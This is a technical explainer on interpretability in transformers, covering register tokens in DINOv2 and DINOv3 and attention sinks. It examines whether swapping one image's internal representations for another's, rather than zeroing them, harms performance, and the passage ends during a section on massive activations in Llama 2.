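# Dispensable internal representations in deep networks: why one input's internal state can sometimes be swapped for another's without loss

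## What does it mean for a network not to need one of its own representations?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer produces intermediate results as vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers call representations of the input. Representations normally differ from one input to the next because the network computes them from the input. A representation is dispensable if the network does its task just as well with one computed from a different input.

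To test whether a trained network needs one of its representations, we can run it on a photograph of a dog, pause partway, and replace one internal vector with the vector from the same place in a run on a photograph of a bus. We then let the computation finish. If the network still outputs "dog", and does so as often as before over thousands of such pairs, it did not need that vector to be about the dog.

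Most experiments of this kind use transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many image models. Readers need to know a little about how a transformer works to see why the overwrite could be harmless.

### Inside a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it almost unchanged to images. Both models first turn the input into a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. In an image, a token is a square patch, so a 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector (768 numbers in the "Base" model), and the model adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position.

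Dosovitskiy and colleagues also put an extra token at the front, the [CLS] token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. Its starting vector is the same for every image. Its final vector represents the whole image, and a classifier predicts the label from it. Some later models add a few more tokens, called register tokens, whose final vectors users normally discard.

Every position now holds one vector, and each layer updates all of them in two steps.

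The attention step moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of i's query with every position's key and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, which gives one score per position. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, producing positive weights that sum to one. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Position i receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The queries and keys therefore determine how much of each position's value reaches position i. A layer runs several of these operations in parallel, called heads (twelve in the Base model), and a further matrix combines their results into one vector of the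 original length.

The feed-forward step processes each position separately, using two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. The weights are the same at every position.

Each step adds its result to its input vector rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added at that position so far. Whatever is in the stream stays there unless a later layer adds a term that cancels it.

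One more operation matters, normalisation. It shifts and rescales the numbers in a vector to a mean of zero and a standard spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each addition. Dosovitskiy and colleagues normalised a copy of the stream before each step, now a common choice, so that with h for the stream a layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

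h_next = h′ + FeedForward(Norm(h′))

*Wavy Transformer* (2025) points out that this placement gives every step standardised inputs. The stream itself can still grow, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that it can do so exponentially with depth. The direction of a stream vector therefore matters much more to the next step than its length.

A single attention step can already link any two positions, however far apart they lie. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads that spread their attention over most of the image in the lowest layers, though the average distance grows with depth. What further layers add is indirect gathering: in layer two, a position receives vectors that already contain what other positions collected in layer one. After twelve layers, twenty-four additions have gone into each stream. A [CLS] or register token starts out identical for all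 images, so whatever is specific to the image in its final vector got there through attention. (Language models of the usual kind are more restricted. Their heads draw only on the current and earlier positions, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, so a position gathers from the text before it.)

### The swap in symbols

Let x be the input and z one chosen representation. We can split the network at z into a function g, which computes z from x, and a function f, the rest of the network, which computes the output y.

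y = f(x, z), with z = g(x)

The x inside f stands for everything about the input that reaches the output without passing through z, chiefly the residual streams at the other positions. This route around z makes a harmless swap possible. If z included the streams at all positions after layer six, y would depend on z alone, and replacing z would produce the other input's answer. The [CLS] token comes close to this when it is a classifier's only input. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, replaced it with its average over many images, and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

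A swap keeps x and takes z from a different input x′:

y_swap = f(x, g(x′))

Here x is the receiver, x′ is the donor, and the network's weights don't change. Shuffling and resample ablation are other names for the operation. It is also a form of activation patching, though people often use activation patching to look for the opposite result, a place where the donor's vector moves the output towards the donor's answer.

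Now let m be a score averaged over many inputs, higher for better outputs, such as the percentage of correct labels. It always judges the output against the right answer for the receiver. Two differences in m capture the contrast that Parodi and colleagues draw between depending on what a vector contains and depending on there being a suitable vector at all:

content dependence = m(own vector) − m(donor's vector)

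presence dependence = m(own vector) − m(zeros, or no vector)

An invented example, with accuracy in per cent and dependence in percentage points:

| Representation | Own vector | Donor's vector | Zeros | Content dependence | Presence dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Q | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 80 | 80 | 35 | 0 | 45 |

P supplies facts about the input that the network gets from nowhere else. Replacing Q with zeros or with another image's vector makes no difference to the score. Replacing R with zeros lowers the score by 45 points, but replacing it with another image's vector does not lower it at all, so the drop cannot come from losing facts about this particular image. Parodi and colleagues report R's pattern for register tokens.

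The definitions also allow content dependence alone. A network might still work after zeroing but fail under a swap, because a donor's vector could give the later layers wrong information, whereas zeros would only remove information.

Presence dependence is also weaker evidence about function than it seems. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a warning from neuroscience. Abruptly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, but after a permanent lesion of the same region, the singing recovers. The abrupt silencing also disrupts downstream circuits. Damage after a removal thus reflects both the loss of the part and the rest of the system's reaction to that loss.

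Experimenters have several things they can put in place of z:

- Zeros: every number in the vector becomes 0.
- The mean: the average of z over many inputs.
- Matched noise: random numbers with the same mean and variance as real values of z.
- Another input's value: the swap proper.
- Deletion: the position leaves the sequence, and no other position can attend to it.

The mean, matched noise and donor vectors remove what is specific to x and are meant to stay near the representation's usual values, so they test for content dependence. Zeros and deletion test for presence dependence. The choice of intervention can completely change the result, as it does for R.

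### Decodable, influential, necessary

A network needs an internal representation z only if changing z makes the output worse. People easily confuse this with two other claims, that one can decode a fact about the input from z and that the output changes when z changes.

A fact is decodable from z if some readout can predict it from z. The usual readout is a linear probe, a single linear layer trained on a network's vectors while the network's weights stay fixed. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) distinguishes this from encoding, which requires only that z and the fact be statistically dependent. Decodability depends on which class of readouts is allowed and how much error is tolerated, and a nonlinear readout may recover a fact that no linear readout can. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina, whose signals carry the identity of the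 object in view but need much further processing before a linear readout could extract it.

Decoding a property from a representation doesn't show whether the network uses it. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* states as a proposition that a readout can recover a property from a representation even when changing that property leaves the classifier's output distribution unchanged. This happens, for example, if one coordinate of z carries the property and f multiplies that coordinate by zero. In a less artificial case, which Hu and colleagues recount, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise.

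A representation is influential if replacing it changes the output, so that f(x, z) differs from f(x, z̃) for some replacement z̃. It is necessary, relative to a given score and replacement, if the replacement lowers the score. A necessary representation must be influential, because the score cannot fall unless some output changes, but an influential representation may not be necessary. Suppose a swap changes the answer on 60 of 1,000 images, turning 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right. The representation influences the output, but accuracy stays the same. Unchanged performance after a swap therefore does not show that the swap had no effect on the outputs.

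In trained transformers too, how well information can be decoded from a representation does not always match how much that representation influences the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a twelve-layer vision transformer to count one to ten black squares and rectangles on an empty background, until it made no errors. They then ran the model on pairs of images, such as one with objects A and B and a copy with B removed, and moved single token vectors from one run to the other. Separately, they trained linear probes to predict the count from each kind of token.

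Object A appears in both the one-object and two-object images. Yet when Huang and Chang moved the middle-layer vector of the token covering A from the two-object run into the one-object run, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. Probes recovered the count only poorly from object tokens at that depth, so the tokens seem to carry real but imprecise information about it. When the donor image had three objects and the receiver had one, the transplanted vector raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

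The relation reversed in the final layers, where probes predicted the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but moving those tokens between runs no longer affected the answer. After the last attention step, moving them cannot affect the answer, because the classifier takes its input from the [CLS] token and information can no longer pass to that token from the patches.

The [CLS] token showed a third pattern. By the middle layers, a probe could decode the count from it with over 90% accuracy, but swapping it there left the model's answer unchanged. A swap transferred the donor's count only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding new signals from the patches to the [CLS] token after the middle layers. In the notation above, the route through x restores what the swap removed. Whether a token can be swapped without loss can therefore depend on the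 layer.

The evidence is limited to a single trained model, artificial images and 20 image pairs, and Huang and Chang call their account of the mechanism preliminary. But they have several clear counterexamples, and one is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use information that can be decoded from it.

### Why the input-specific part is there at all

Training adjusts each weight in whatever direction lowers the loss, the measure of error on the training task. If z is the representation in question, the weights in g that produce it receive their correction through z:

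change in loss per weight = (change in loss per unit of z) × (change in z per weight)

If the loss were flat over all the values that z takes for different inputs, the first factor would be zero, and no correction would push g to fit z to the input. Why, then, would training fit a vector to the input if removing the input-specific part does not raise the loss?

Input-specific content can arise without serving a purpose, because training may not discourage it even when nothing encourages it. Assuming that such content needs a reason to exist may be part of why dispensable representations seem puzzling. In a transformer, the same matrices compute queries, keys and values at every position, and the same feed-forward weights act on all of them. Training shapes those weights for the patches, where content matters, but they also apply to the extra tokens. Any token that attends to patches will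 therefore pick up traces of the image, whether or not a later step uses them.

The content may then be a by-product, but this is a guess until someone tests it against the alternatives. If the training loss depended on content that the experimenter's score m does not measure, a different score should reveal the harm from the swap. If another token holds a copy, damaging both should reduce performance far more than damaging either one alone. If later layers correct for the foreign vector, their outputs should change when it is swapped in.

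## What happened when register tokens were swapped between images?

Register tokens were introduced to fix a fault in large image models. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) examined DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. About 2% of its patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These long vectors appeared mostly on background patches that looked much like their neighbours.

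Linear probes recovered less information about a token's own patch from long tokens than from ordinary ones. They predicted the patch's position correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from a long one. The long tokens held more information about the image as a whole. A classifier given one randomly chosen patch token identified the type of aircraft 79.1% of the time when the token was long and 17.1% of the time when it was ordinary. Darcet and colleagues inferred that a large model, after enough training, uses the positions of uninformative patches to hold and process global information and loses the local detail there.

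They instead provided the working space in a few added register tokens, which represent no part of the image. Models trained this way no longer produced the long patch vectors. One register was enough to remove these vectors, but they settled on four.

If registers do hold global information about the image in hand, another image's registers ought to be a poor substitute.

### The models and the tests

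Parodi and colleagues compared three pretrained models: DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers, and DINOv3, a successor that also has four. DINOv3's training adds Gram anchoring, a loss term that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier snapshot of the model. They used each model in two sizes, ViT-S (21 million parameters and vectors of 384 numbers) and ViT-B (86 million parameters and vectors of 768 numbers). Both sizes have twelve layers, or blocks.

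The models' weights stayed frozen. Four tests used the vectors that came out of the last block:

- Classification: a linear probe predicts one of 1,000 ImageNet categories from the [CLS] token. The probe had 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.
- Retrieval: random cropping, flipping and colour changes produce two views of each of 2,000 images. The score is how often the nearest match to one view is the other view of the same image.
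- Correspondence: for a patch in one view, the most similar patch in the other view must lie within one patch of the true location. There were 2,000 pairs of views.
- Segmentation: a linear probe assigns each patch one of 21 classes from the Pascal VOC 2012 data set. For each class, the score divides the area where prediction and truth overlap by the total area they cover, and then averages over classes.

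None of these tests takes a register as input, so a register can affect the scores only by influencing the [CLS] and patch tokens through attention inside the network.

After every block, Parodi and colleagues replaced all the registers with zeros, their average (mean-substitution), matched noise (noise-substitution) or registers from other images in the same batch (shuffling). A batch is the group of images that the network processes together. They computed the average separately for each layer, over 5,000 images. Averaging over only 100 images changed classification by at most 0.1 points.

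### The scores

The results for the ViT-S models are below, with scores in per cent. The patch cosine compares the direction of each patch's final vector with its direction in the unaltered run, and 1 means no change.

| Model | Registers | Classification | Correspondence | Segmentation | Patch cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers | Own | 67.3 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 1.000 |
| | Zeros | 48.4 | 64.3 | 61.7 | 0.605 |
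| | Mean | 67.0 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 0.959 |
| | Noise | 67.0 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 0.955 |
| | Shuffled | 67.8 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 0.952 |
| DINOv3 | Own | 62.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 1.000 |
| | Zeros | 25.4 | 57.8 | 47.6 | 0.584 |
| | Mean | 62.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 0.999 |
| | Noise | 62.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 0.998 |
| | Shuffled | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 0.998 |

Zeroing DINOv3's registers lowered its classification accuracy by 36.6 points and its segmentation score by 30.9 points. Shuffling the registers between images lowered neither score. Classification therefore depends on the registers being present, but not on which image they came from. In DINOv2 with registers, zeroing them lowered accuracy by 18.9 points, while shuffling them raised it by half a point.

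Parodi and colleagues use the cosines to rule out the trivial explanation that the replacements never altered the features. In DINOv3, however, the patches barely changed. Their cosine was 0.998, so a readout of them should give nearly the same score, and the segmentation result mostly reflects this similarity. DINOv2 provides a stronger test because its cosine was lower, at 0.952, and segmentation still fell by only 0.1 points.

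Replacing the registers with zeros also lowered the larger models' scores, while the three other replacements barely changed them. DINOv3 at ViT-B size scored 73.3% on classification with its own registers, 36.8% with zeros and 73.4% with each of the other replacements. On segmentation, it scored 83.4% with its own registers, 59.6% with zeros and 83.3% to 83.4% with the others. DINOv2 with registers scored 74.5% on classification with its own registers, 55.2% with zeros and 74.3% to 74.7% with the others.

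With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 67% has a standard error of about half a point, so the gains and losses in the classification column are about as large as chance would produce. Correspondence scores fell under all three replacements in all four models with registers, by 0.1 to 0.3 points in the small DINOv3 and by 0.7 to 0.8 points in the larger DINOv2. (Parodi and colleagues report that the largest gap on any task for the larger DINOv3 was 0.4 points, but their table has a gap of 0.6 for correspondence with noise.) No single drop is convincing, and the twelve comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same models and the same kind of image pairs, but all twelve scores would not usually fall by chance alone. Registers may carry a little image-specific content that improves patch matching by less than one point.

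### What each image received

The shuffle differs from the swap in the previous section, where one donor x′ supplied the whole representation. Parodi and colleagues drew a new permutation after each block. Let r₍ₗ₎(i) be the registers in image i's run after block l and its shuffle, and let π₍ₗ₎ be the permutation at that depth. The block first computes updated registers u from whatever registers the run now contains, together with the image's own other tokens:

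u₍ₗ₎(i) = Block₍ₗ₎(r₍ₗ₋₁₎(i), patches and [CLS] of image i)

Then the shuffle gives image i the result from another image's run:

r₍ₗ₎(i) = u₍ₗ₎(π₍ₗ₎(i))

Consider the registers in a dog photograph's run after the third shuffle. Perhaps they have just come from a bus photograph's run. But the bus run had received its registers from a beach one block earlier, and the beach run had received them from a teapot. Because each block adds to the residual stream, such a register is a sum:

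learned start + update from the teapot + update from the beach + update from the bus

By the last block, a register can contain updates from eleven different images, so no single image would have produced its vector in an ordinary run.

Repeated shuffling is in one respect a stricter test than a single swap. After a swap at layer six alone, the registers could gather information about the receiving image again in layers seven to twelve, as Huang and Chang suggest the [CLS] token does in their counting model. With repeated shuffling, whatever a register collects from the dog photograph in one block goes to another image before any later block can use it. The dog's patches never get information about the dog back from a register, except in the rare cases when a permutation returns a register to its own image. The scores hold up anyway, so they cannot be explained by registers recovering after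 a swap.

In another respect the test is milder. Updates in one donor's registers would all come from the same bus and might reinforce each other, while updates from eleven unrelated images would partly cancel. Suppose for simplicity that each update has an image-specific part of length 1. Eleven such parts add up to a length of 11 if they point the same way, but typically to only √11, or about 3.3, if they point in unrelated directions. The foreign signal would then be less than a third as strong. The reduction is smaller if later blocks add larger updates than earlier ones, since the most recent donor then dominates.

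Mean-substitution tests whether the network needs facts about the current image from its registers as strongly as cross-image shuffling does, because an average is the same for every image. Shuffling, which Parodi and colleagues describe as the strongest test of content dependence, adds real register vectors with wrong information in them. A harder test of this kind would use a single donor image, recording its registers at every layer of an ordinary run and inserting them at the same layers of another image's run. Since the shuffle was harmless, this would probably be harmless too, but the shuffle result doesn't prove it.

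The batch's contents also matter, as Parodi and colleagues acknowledge. If a batch contained only images of dogs, each image would receive registers from another dog image, and the shuffle would preserve any information about the category. They give no batch size for this step. Mean- and noise-substitution don't have this weakness, and their scores are almost the same as those from shuffling.

### Which features did the probes learn from?

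Two of the tests depend on a trained probe, and how it was trained affects what the scores mean. Parodi and colleagues don't specify whether they fit one probe on features from unaltered runs and applied it to features from altered runs, or fit a new probe for each condition on features from runs with the same alteration.

If the same probe is used throughout, a steady score after shuffling means that the features still work with a probe trained without shuffled registers. If a new probe is trained for each condition, a steady score means only that some linear probe can recover the categories, since training might have compensated for changes in the features.

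Damage from zeroing also means something different in the two designs. A fixed probe can fail because the features have moved, even if all the information is still there. A probe trained on the zeroed features is already fitted to them, so its failure would mean that the information was harder to extract with any linear readout.

The correspondence test avoids this problem because it compares patch vectors directly, without training anything. Its score changed by at most 0.8 points under any of the plausible replacements, which makes it the most reliable of the three results, though it is also the only one with a hint of a real loss.

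Retrieval also involves no training, but it detected damage poorly. In the small DINOv2 with registers, even zeroing the registers lowered retrieval by only 0.6 points, while classification fell by 18.9. The task is easy, since the unaltered DINOv2 models score above 99%, and both views of an image are altered in the same way. If zeroing shifts every image's vector similarly, the two views can remain each other's nearest match. Steady retrieval after a swap would therefore have been weak evidence that the swap was harmless, and Parodi and colleagues report the plausible replacements only for the other three tests.

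The classification probe was also fairly weak. Trained on forty images per category, it reached 67.3% accuracy with the small DINOv2 with registers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.65% for the same kind of model with its official linear classifier. A better classifier distinguishes categories that the weaker one confuses, and a swap might remove some of those distinctions. The segmentation and correspondence scores show no sign of such a loss in the patches, but they don't measure the [CLS] token.

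### Zeroed patches and replaced [CLS] tokens

To check whether zeroing any four tokens would be as harmful, Parodi and colleagues zeroed four randomly chosen patch tokens instead of the registers, and repeated this with five random choices. Their supplement gives classification losses of 0.5 to 1.0 points for the ViT-S models and at most 2.3 points for ViT-B, so the large losses are specific to the registers. But the comparison is uneven, because the [CLS] token directs a large share of its attention to the registers (17.9% in the last layer of the small DINOv2 and 29.1% in DINOv3), and four patches out of roughly 200 would normally receive much less.

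The other control replaced the [CLS] token with its average, which left 0.1% accuracy, as zeroing did. Parodi and colleagues take this as evidence that only registers are insensitive to replacement, whereas [CLS] content is specific to the image. The contrast is correct, but the result was certain in advance, because they replaced the token after every block, including the last, and the probe has no other input. The probe therefore received the same vector for every image and could not tell the images apart. The result confirms that the replacement code worked, but it doesn't show that replacing a token with its average would reveal whether its content matters when the token, like a register, affects the output only through other tokens.

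The effect of [CLS] on the patches is more informative, because information can also reach them by other routes. Zeroing [CLS] in the small DINOv2 without registers lowered segmentation from 70.8% to 33.7% and correspondence from 72.0% to 56.1%. In the models with registers, neither score fell by more than 0.8 points. On SPair-71k, a set of 12,234 pairs of real photographs with matching points, the loss was 22.9 points without registers and about half a point or less with them. Parodi and colleagues conclude that registers buffer the patches, which no longer depend on [CLS] for global context.

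This conclusion rests on zeroing, a method whose results the paper shows to be misleading for registers. The patches in plain DINOv2 might need the information about the image in [CLS], or they might only need a typical [CLS] vector in its place. Replacing [CLS] with its mean and then measuring segmentation would distinguish these possibilities, but the paper reports that replacement only for classification. The zeroing does show that adding registers changes how the patches respond to a damaged [CLS] token.

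The models also differ when no tokens are replaced. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the patch vectors of one image spread over. In the last layer, its median was 13.5 in the small DINOv2, 8.7 in the version with registers and 4.0 in DINOv3. The models with registers thus had more compact patch representations. But DINOv3 also differs in its patch size, its way of marking positions and its training recipe, so its lower figure can't be attributed to registers alone.

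### From "load-bearing" to a narrower conclusion

Parodi's earlier blog post, *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, gives registers a larger role. It describes them as "load-bearing" and advises users to include them among the features they extract from a model. Yet it already reports the mean-substitution result, a loss of 0.3 points for DINOv2 and a gain of 0.1 for DINOv3, and concludes that the image-specific content of registers is irrelevant. On this reading, registers matter because their presence gives the model targets for attention.

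The blog post and the paper report the same main figures for zeroing but describe the procedure differently. In the blog post, Parodi says the outputs of the final layer were zeroed. That can't have produced the figures, because no attention step remains after that point to pass the effect on to the [CLS] and patch tokens. The paper's procedure, replacement after every block, fits the losses.

The paper adds the noise and shuffling conditions and draws a narrower conclusion. Parodi and colleagues argue that performance in tests on frozen features depends on plausible register-like vectors, not on the exact values for the image. They also put less weight on individual registers than the blog post did. Zeroing the small DINOv3's registers one at a time lowered performance by 7.0 points in total, while zeroing all four together lowered it by 36.6. In the post, Parodi took the difference as confirmation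 that the registers work as a coordinated system. The paper treats single-register zeroing only as a measure of sensitivity to unusual vectors. Class information can be decoded from individual registers, but the tests don't appear to require it.

The advice to keep registers as features has little support. When Baxevanakis and colleagues trained classifiers on the [CLS] token and the average patch, adding the registers lowered accuracy from 82.28% to 82.12% in the small DINOv2 model and from 85.07% to 84.92% in the base model. The large model gained 0.12 percentage points, which they think may be due to chance.

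Related evidence suggests that the learned part of a register is also replaceable. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* made registers part of training, but *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to add untrained registers to a finished model, with results comparable to models trained with them. The 2025 paper concerns whether a network must train with registers to use them. It doesn't test whether a register must match the image, which Parodi and colleagues set out to measure.

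### How far the result extends

Researchers usually evaluate DINO models with frozen-feature tests, which cover only some of the models' uses. Parodi and colleagues leave open whether registers matter when a user fine-tunes the network, adapts it from a few examples or generates images from its features. They also note that replacing the registers at every layer could hide a dependence at particular layers, which replacing them at one layer, or only at late ones, might reveal. The result may not hold for other kinds of token or for models outside the DINO family.

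The evidence for the swap itself comes from a single short study, listed in CVF's *How Do Vision Models Work?* (2026), the Computer Vision Foundation's online page for a workshop at the CVPR conference in June 2026. The same group replicated the result at ViT-B size using the same procedure, which makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to the small models but doesn't rule out a flaw in the method.

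The swap result is also limited by model size. In DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues found the long patch vectors only in the three largest sizes, from ViT-Large upwards, and Baxevanakis and colleagues likewise found none in the small and base versions. Parodi and colleagues swapped registers only in models of sizes at which DINOv2 doesn't develop the fault that registers were meant to fix. In the larger models, patches took on global information before registers replaced them in that role. Registers may therefore do more in those models, but the swap hasn't been tried there.

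## Why does a vector of zeros do damage when another image's vector does not?

A register affects the other tokens only through its key, which helps determine how much attention it gets, and its value, which they receive in proportion to that attention. Parodi and colleagues argue that zeros do damage because registers don't normally look like that, and that the disturbance spreads through all the later layers. On this account, another image's register is harmless because its key and value are close to the usual ones.

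### From zeros to a changed patch

Suppose an experimenter has set a register to zero at the end of a block. The next block begins by normalising it. The numbers are still all 0 after the rescaling (implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by a spread of zero), so only the learned offset b survives:

Norm(0) = scale × 0 + b = b

The block multiplies b by its key matrix to get the register's key. That key is the same for every image and for all four registers. Training never adjusted the network to it, because the registers did not hold zeros during training. An ordinary register has a key that matches many of the other tokens' queries, whereas the key made from b would match them only by accident. (Some language models use a normalisation without an offset. A zero vector then stays zero, and if the layer adds no constant to its keys, the token's score is exactly 0 with every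 query.)

In an invented example of the lower score's effect, one attention head attends to a register and 196 patches, and each patch has a score, or logit, of 0. If the register's score is s, its share of the attention is e^s / (e^s + 196).

| Register holds | Register's score | Register's share | Each patch's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own vector | 4 | 21.8% | 0.40% |
| Donor's vector | 3.9 | 20.1% | 0.41% |
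| Zeros | 0 | 0.5% | 0.51% |

Let r be the register's value and p the average value of the patches. The token doing the attending receives:

own vector: 0.218 r + 0.782 p

donor's vector: 0.201 r′ + 0.799 p

zeros: 0.005 r₀ + 0.995 p

Replacing the register's vector with zeros removes nearly all of its contribution to the token and increases the patches' contribution by 27%. The donor's vector increases the patches' contribution by only 2%, and the rest of the change depends on how much r′ differs from r. Zeroing does more damage when the register normally receives a larger share of the attention. If it normally received 90% of a head's attention, zeroing it would multiply the patches' contribution by about ten.

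This kind of change affects every token that attends to the register. The altered patch and [CLS] tokens then produce altered queries, keys and values in the next block, where the experimenter has zeroed the registers again. After a few blocks, even the attention between patches has changed.

### Measured changes in attention

To measure the change, Parodi and colleagues compared attention weights with and without the replacement, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two sets of weights P and Q with average M, it is

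JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

It is 0 when the two sets are identical and never exceeds 0.69 with natural logarithms. In the invented example, it is 0.07 for the vector of zeros and 0.0002 for the donor's vector.

The last-layer divergences in the real models are below, along with the share of the [CLS] token's attention that goes to the registers in an unaltered run.

| Model | Divergence, zeros | Divergence, mean | [CLS] attention to registers |
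|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers, ViT-S | 0.144 | 0.005 | 17.9% |
| DINOv3, ViT-S | 0.177 | 0.001 | 29.1% |
| DINOv2 with registers, ViT-B | 0.232 | 0.009 | 25.6% |
| DINOv3, ViT-B | 0.183 | 0.002 | 30.6% |

In the small DINOv3, zeroing changed attention 177 times as much as mean-substitution did. The divergence was zero in the first layer, which received the same input in both runs, and grew with depth, as expected if the disturbance accumulates. Parodi and colleagues give no divergence for shuffled registers, but they report that every plausible replacement preserved the [CLS] token's division of attention.

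Zeros do less damage to some tokens than to others. Zeroing the [CLS] token gave last-layer divergences of only 0.026 and 0.010 in the two small models with registers. Parodi and colleagues suggest that [CLS] mostly collects information from other tokens, so few computations elsewhere rely on it. This fits the softmax example, in which a token that receives little attention can lose only that small amount when it is zeroed.

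However, the size of the divergence does not predict the size of the damage. In the ViT-B models, zeroing changed attention more in DINOv2 than in DINOv3, but DINOv2 lost only about half as much classification accuracy. The divergence also combines attention lost by the registers with changes among the other tokens, and it does not include the value vectors.

The timing of the damage is also hard to establish. When Parodi and colleagues applied the classification test to intermediate layers of DINOv3, zeroing the registers improved accuracy in those layers and became strongly harmful only in the last two. They conclude that the network comes to depend on its registers late, although attention to them builds up from the middle layers onwards. But even in unaltered runs, accuracy emerges only in the last two layers, so the test could hardly have detected earlier damage.

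### What attention sinks are for

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention whatever the input. Researchers first described sinks in language models, where the sink is usually the first token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) recounts a common explanation. The softmax makes attention weights sum to one even when no token is relevant to the query, so the surplus attention must go to some token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) adds that the first token's value is close to zero, so attention paid to it contributes almost nothing to the output.

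In vision transformers, attention sinks serve two functions. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, call these functions "adaptive NOP", after the computer instruction that does nothing, and "broadcast". In a NOP head, tokens attend to a sink with a value vector near zero, so the head adds almost nothing to their residual streams. In a broadcast head, the sink's value vector has ordinary length, and many tokens receive the same vector from it.

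Simple algebra shows why a NOP sink needs a short value. Suppose the sink takes at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no value is longer than V. The other tokens together contribute at most εV, so the sink's own contribution cannot be longer than δ + εV. Dividing by its share gives

length of the sink's value ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink receives 95% of the attention, no value vector is longer than 5, and the output's length is at most 0.1, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.37.

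Fesser and colleagues then separately changed sinks' values and the attention sinks receive, which cannot be done by zeroing a whole register. They measured how far each change moved the patches' final vectors.

| Intervention | NOP sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use the head's average sink value | Little change | Much less than with an ordinary token's value |
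| Use a sink value from another image | Little change | Much less than with an ordinary token's value |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large change | Large change |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large change | Large change |

Another image's value is a fairly good substitute in both kinds of head. In a NOP head, even a zero value does little harm as long as the sink keeps its attention. If the sink loses that attention, other tokens receive it, and the head adds an update it would normally suppress. In a broadcast head, losing the attention also deprives the patches of a vector they normally share. Fesser and colleagues had described broadcast sinks as distributing global information, but they infer from the donor test that the shared vector is largely the same for every image in the heads they tested.

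These results are relevant to registers because Fesser and colleagues found that, in the giant version of DINOv2 with registers, the registers had taken over most of the attention that other sinks receive in a model without registers. Most of the register sinks had short values and looked like NOP sinks, and a smaller group looked like broadcast sinks. Zeroing a register's whole vector would therefore harm the two kinds of head in different ways.

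Training experiments also support the idea that sinks let a head do nothing. Fesser and colleagues trained a large vision transformer with gates that can shut down a head's output directly. Detected NOP sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero. Broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image, so the gates replaced only one of the two functions.

Work on language models is less unified. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, argue that sinks make some heads concentrate on nearby words. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to a particular circuit, but other models have sinks without one or another of its components, so no single mechanism can produce them all. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examines 11 model families and describes weaker sinks in the middle layers, where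 certain feed-forward steps turn a token's vector towards the direction of the main sink and the token begins to draw attention too. So a vector's direction can make a token a sink, wherever the vector came from. If registers from different images point roughly the same way, a donor's register would keep that direction, and so would an average of many registers.

### The precedent in language models

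*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found the same contrast between substituting zeros and substituting averages two years before the register experiment. In Llama 2 7B, a language model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, a few numbers were about 10,000 times as large as the typical one. These "massive activations" appeared at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, always in the same two places in the vector. The larger of the two averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141.

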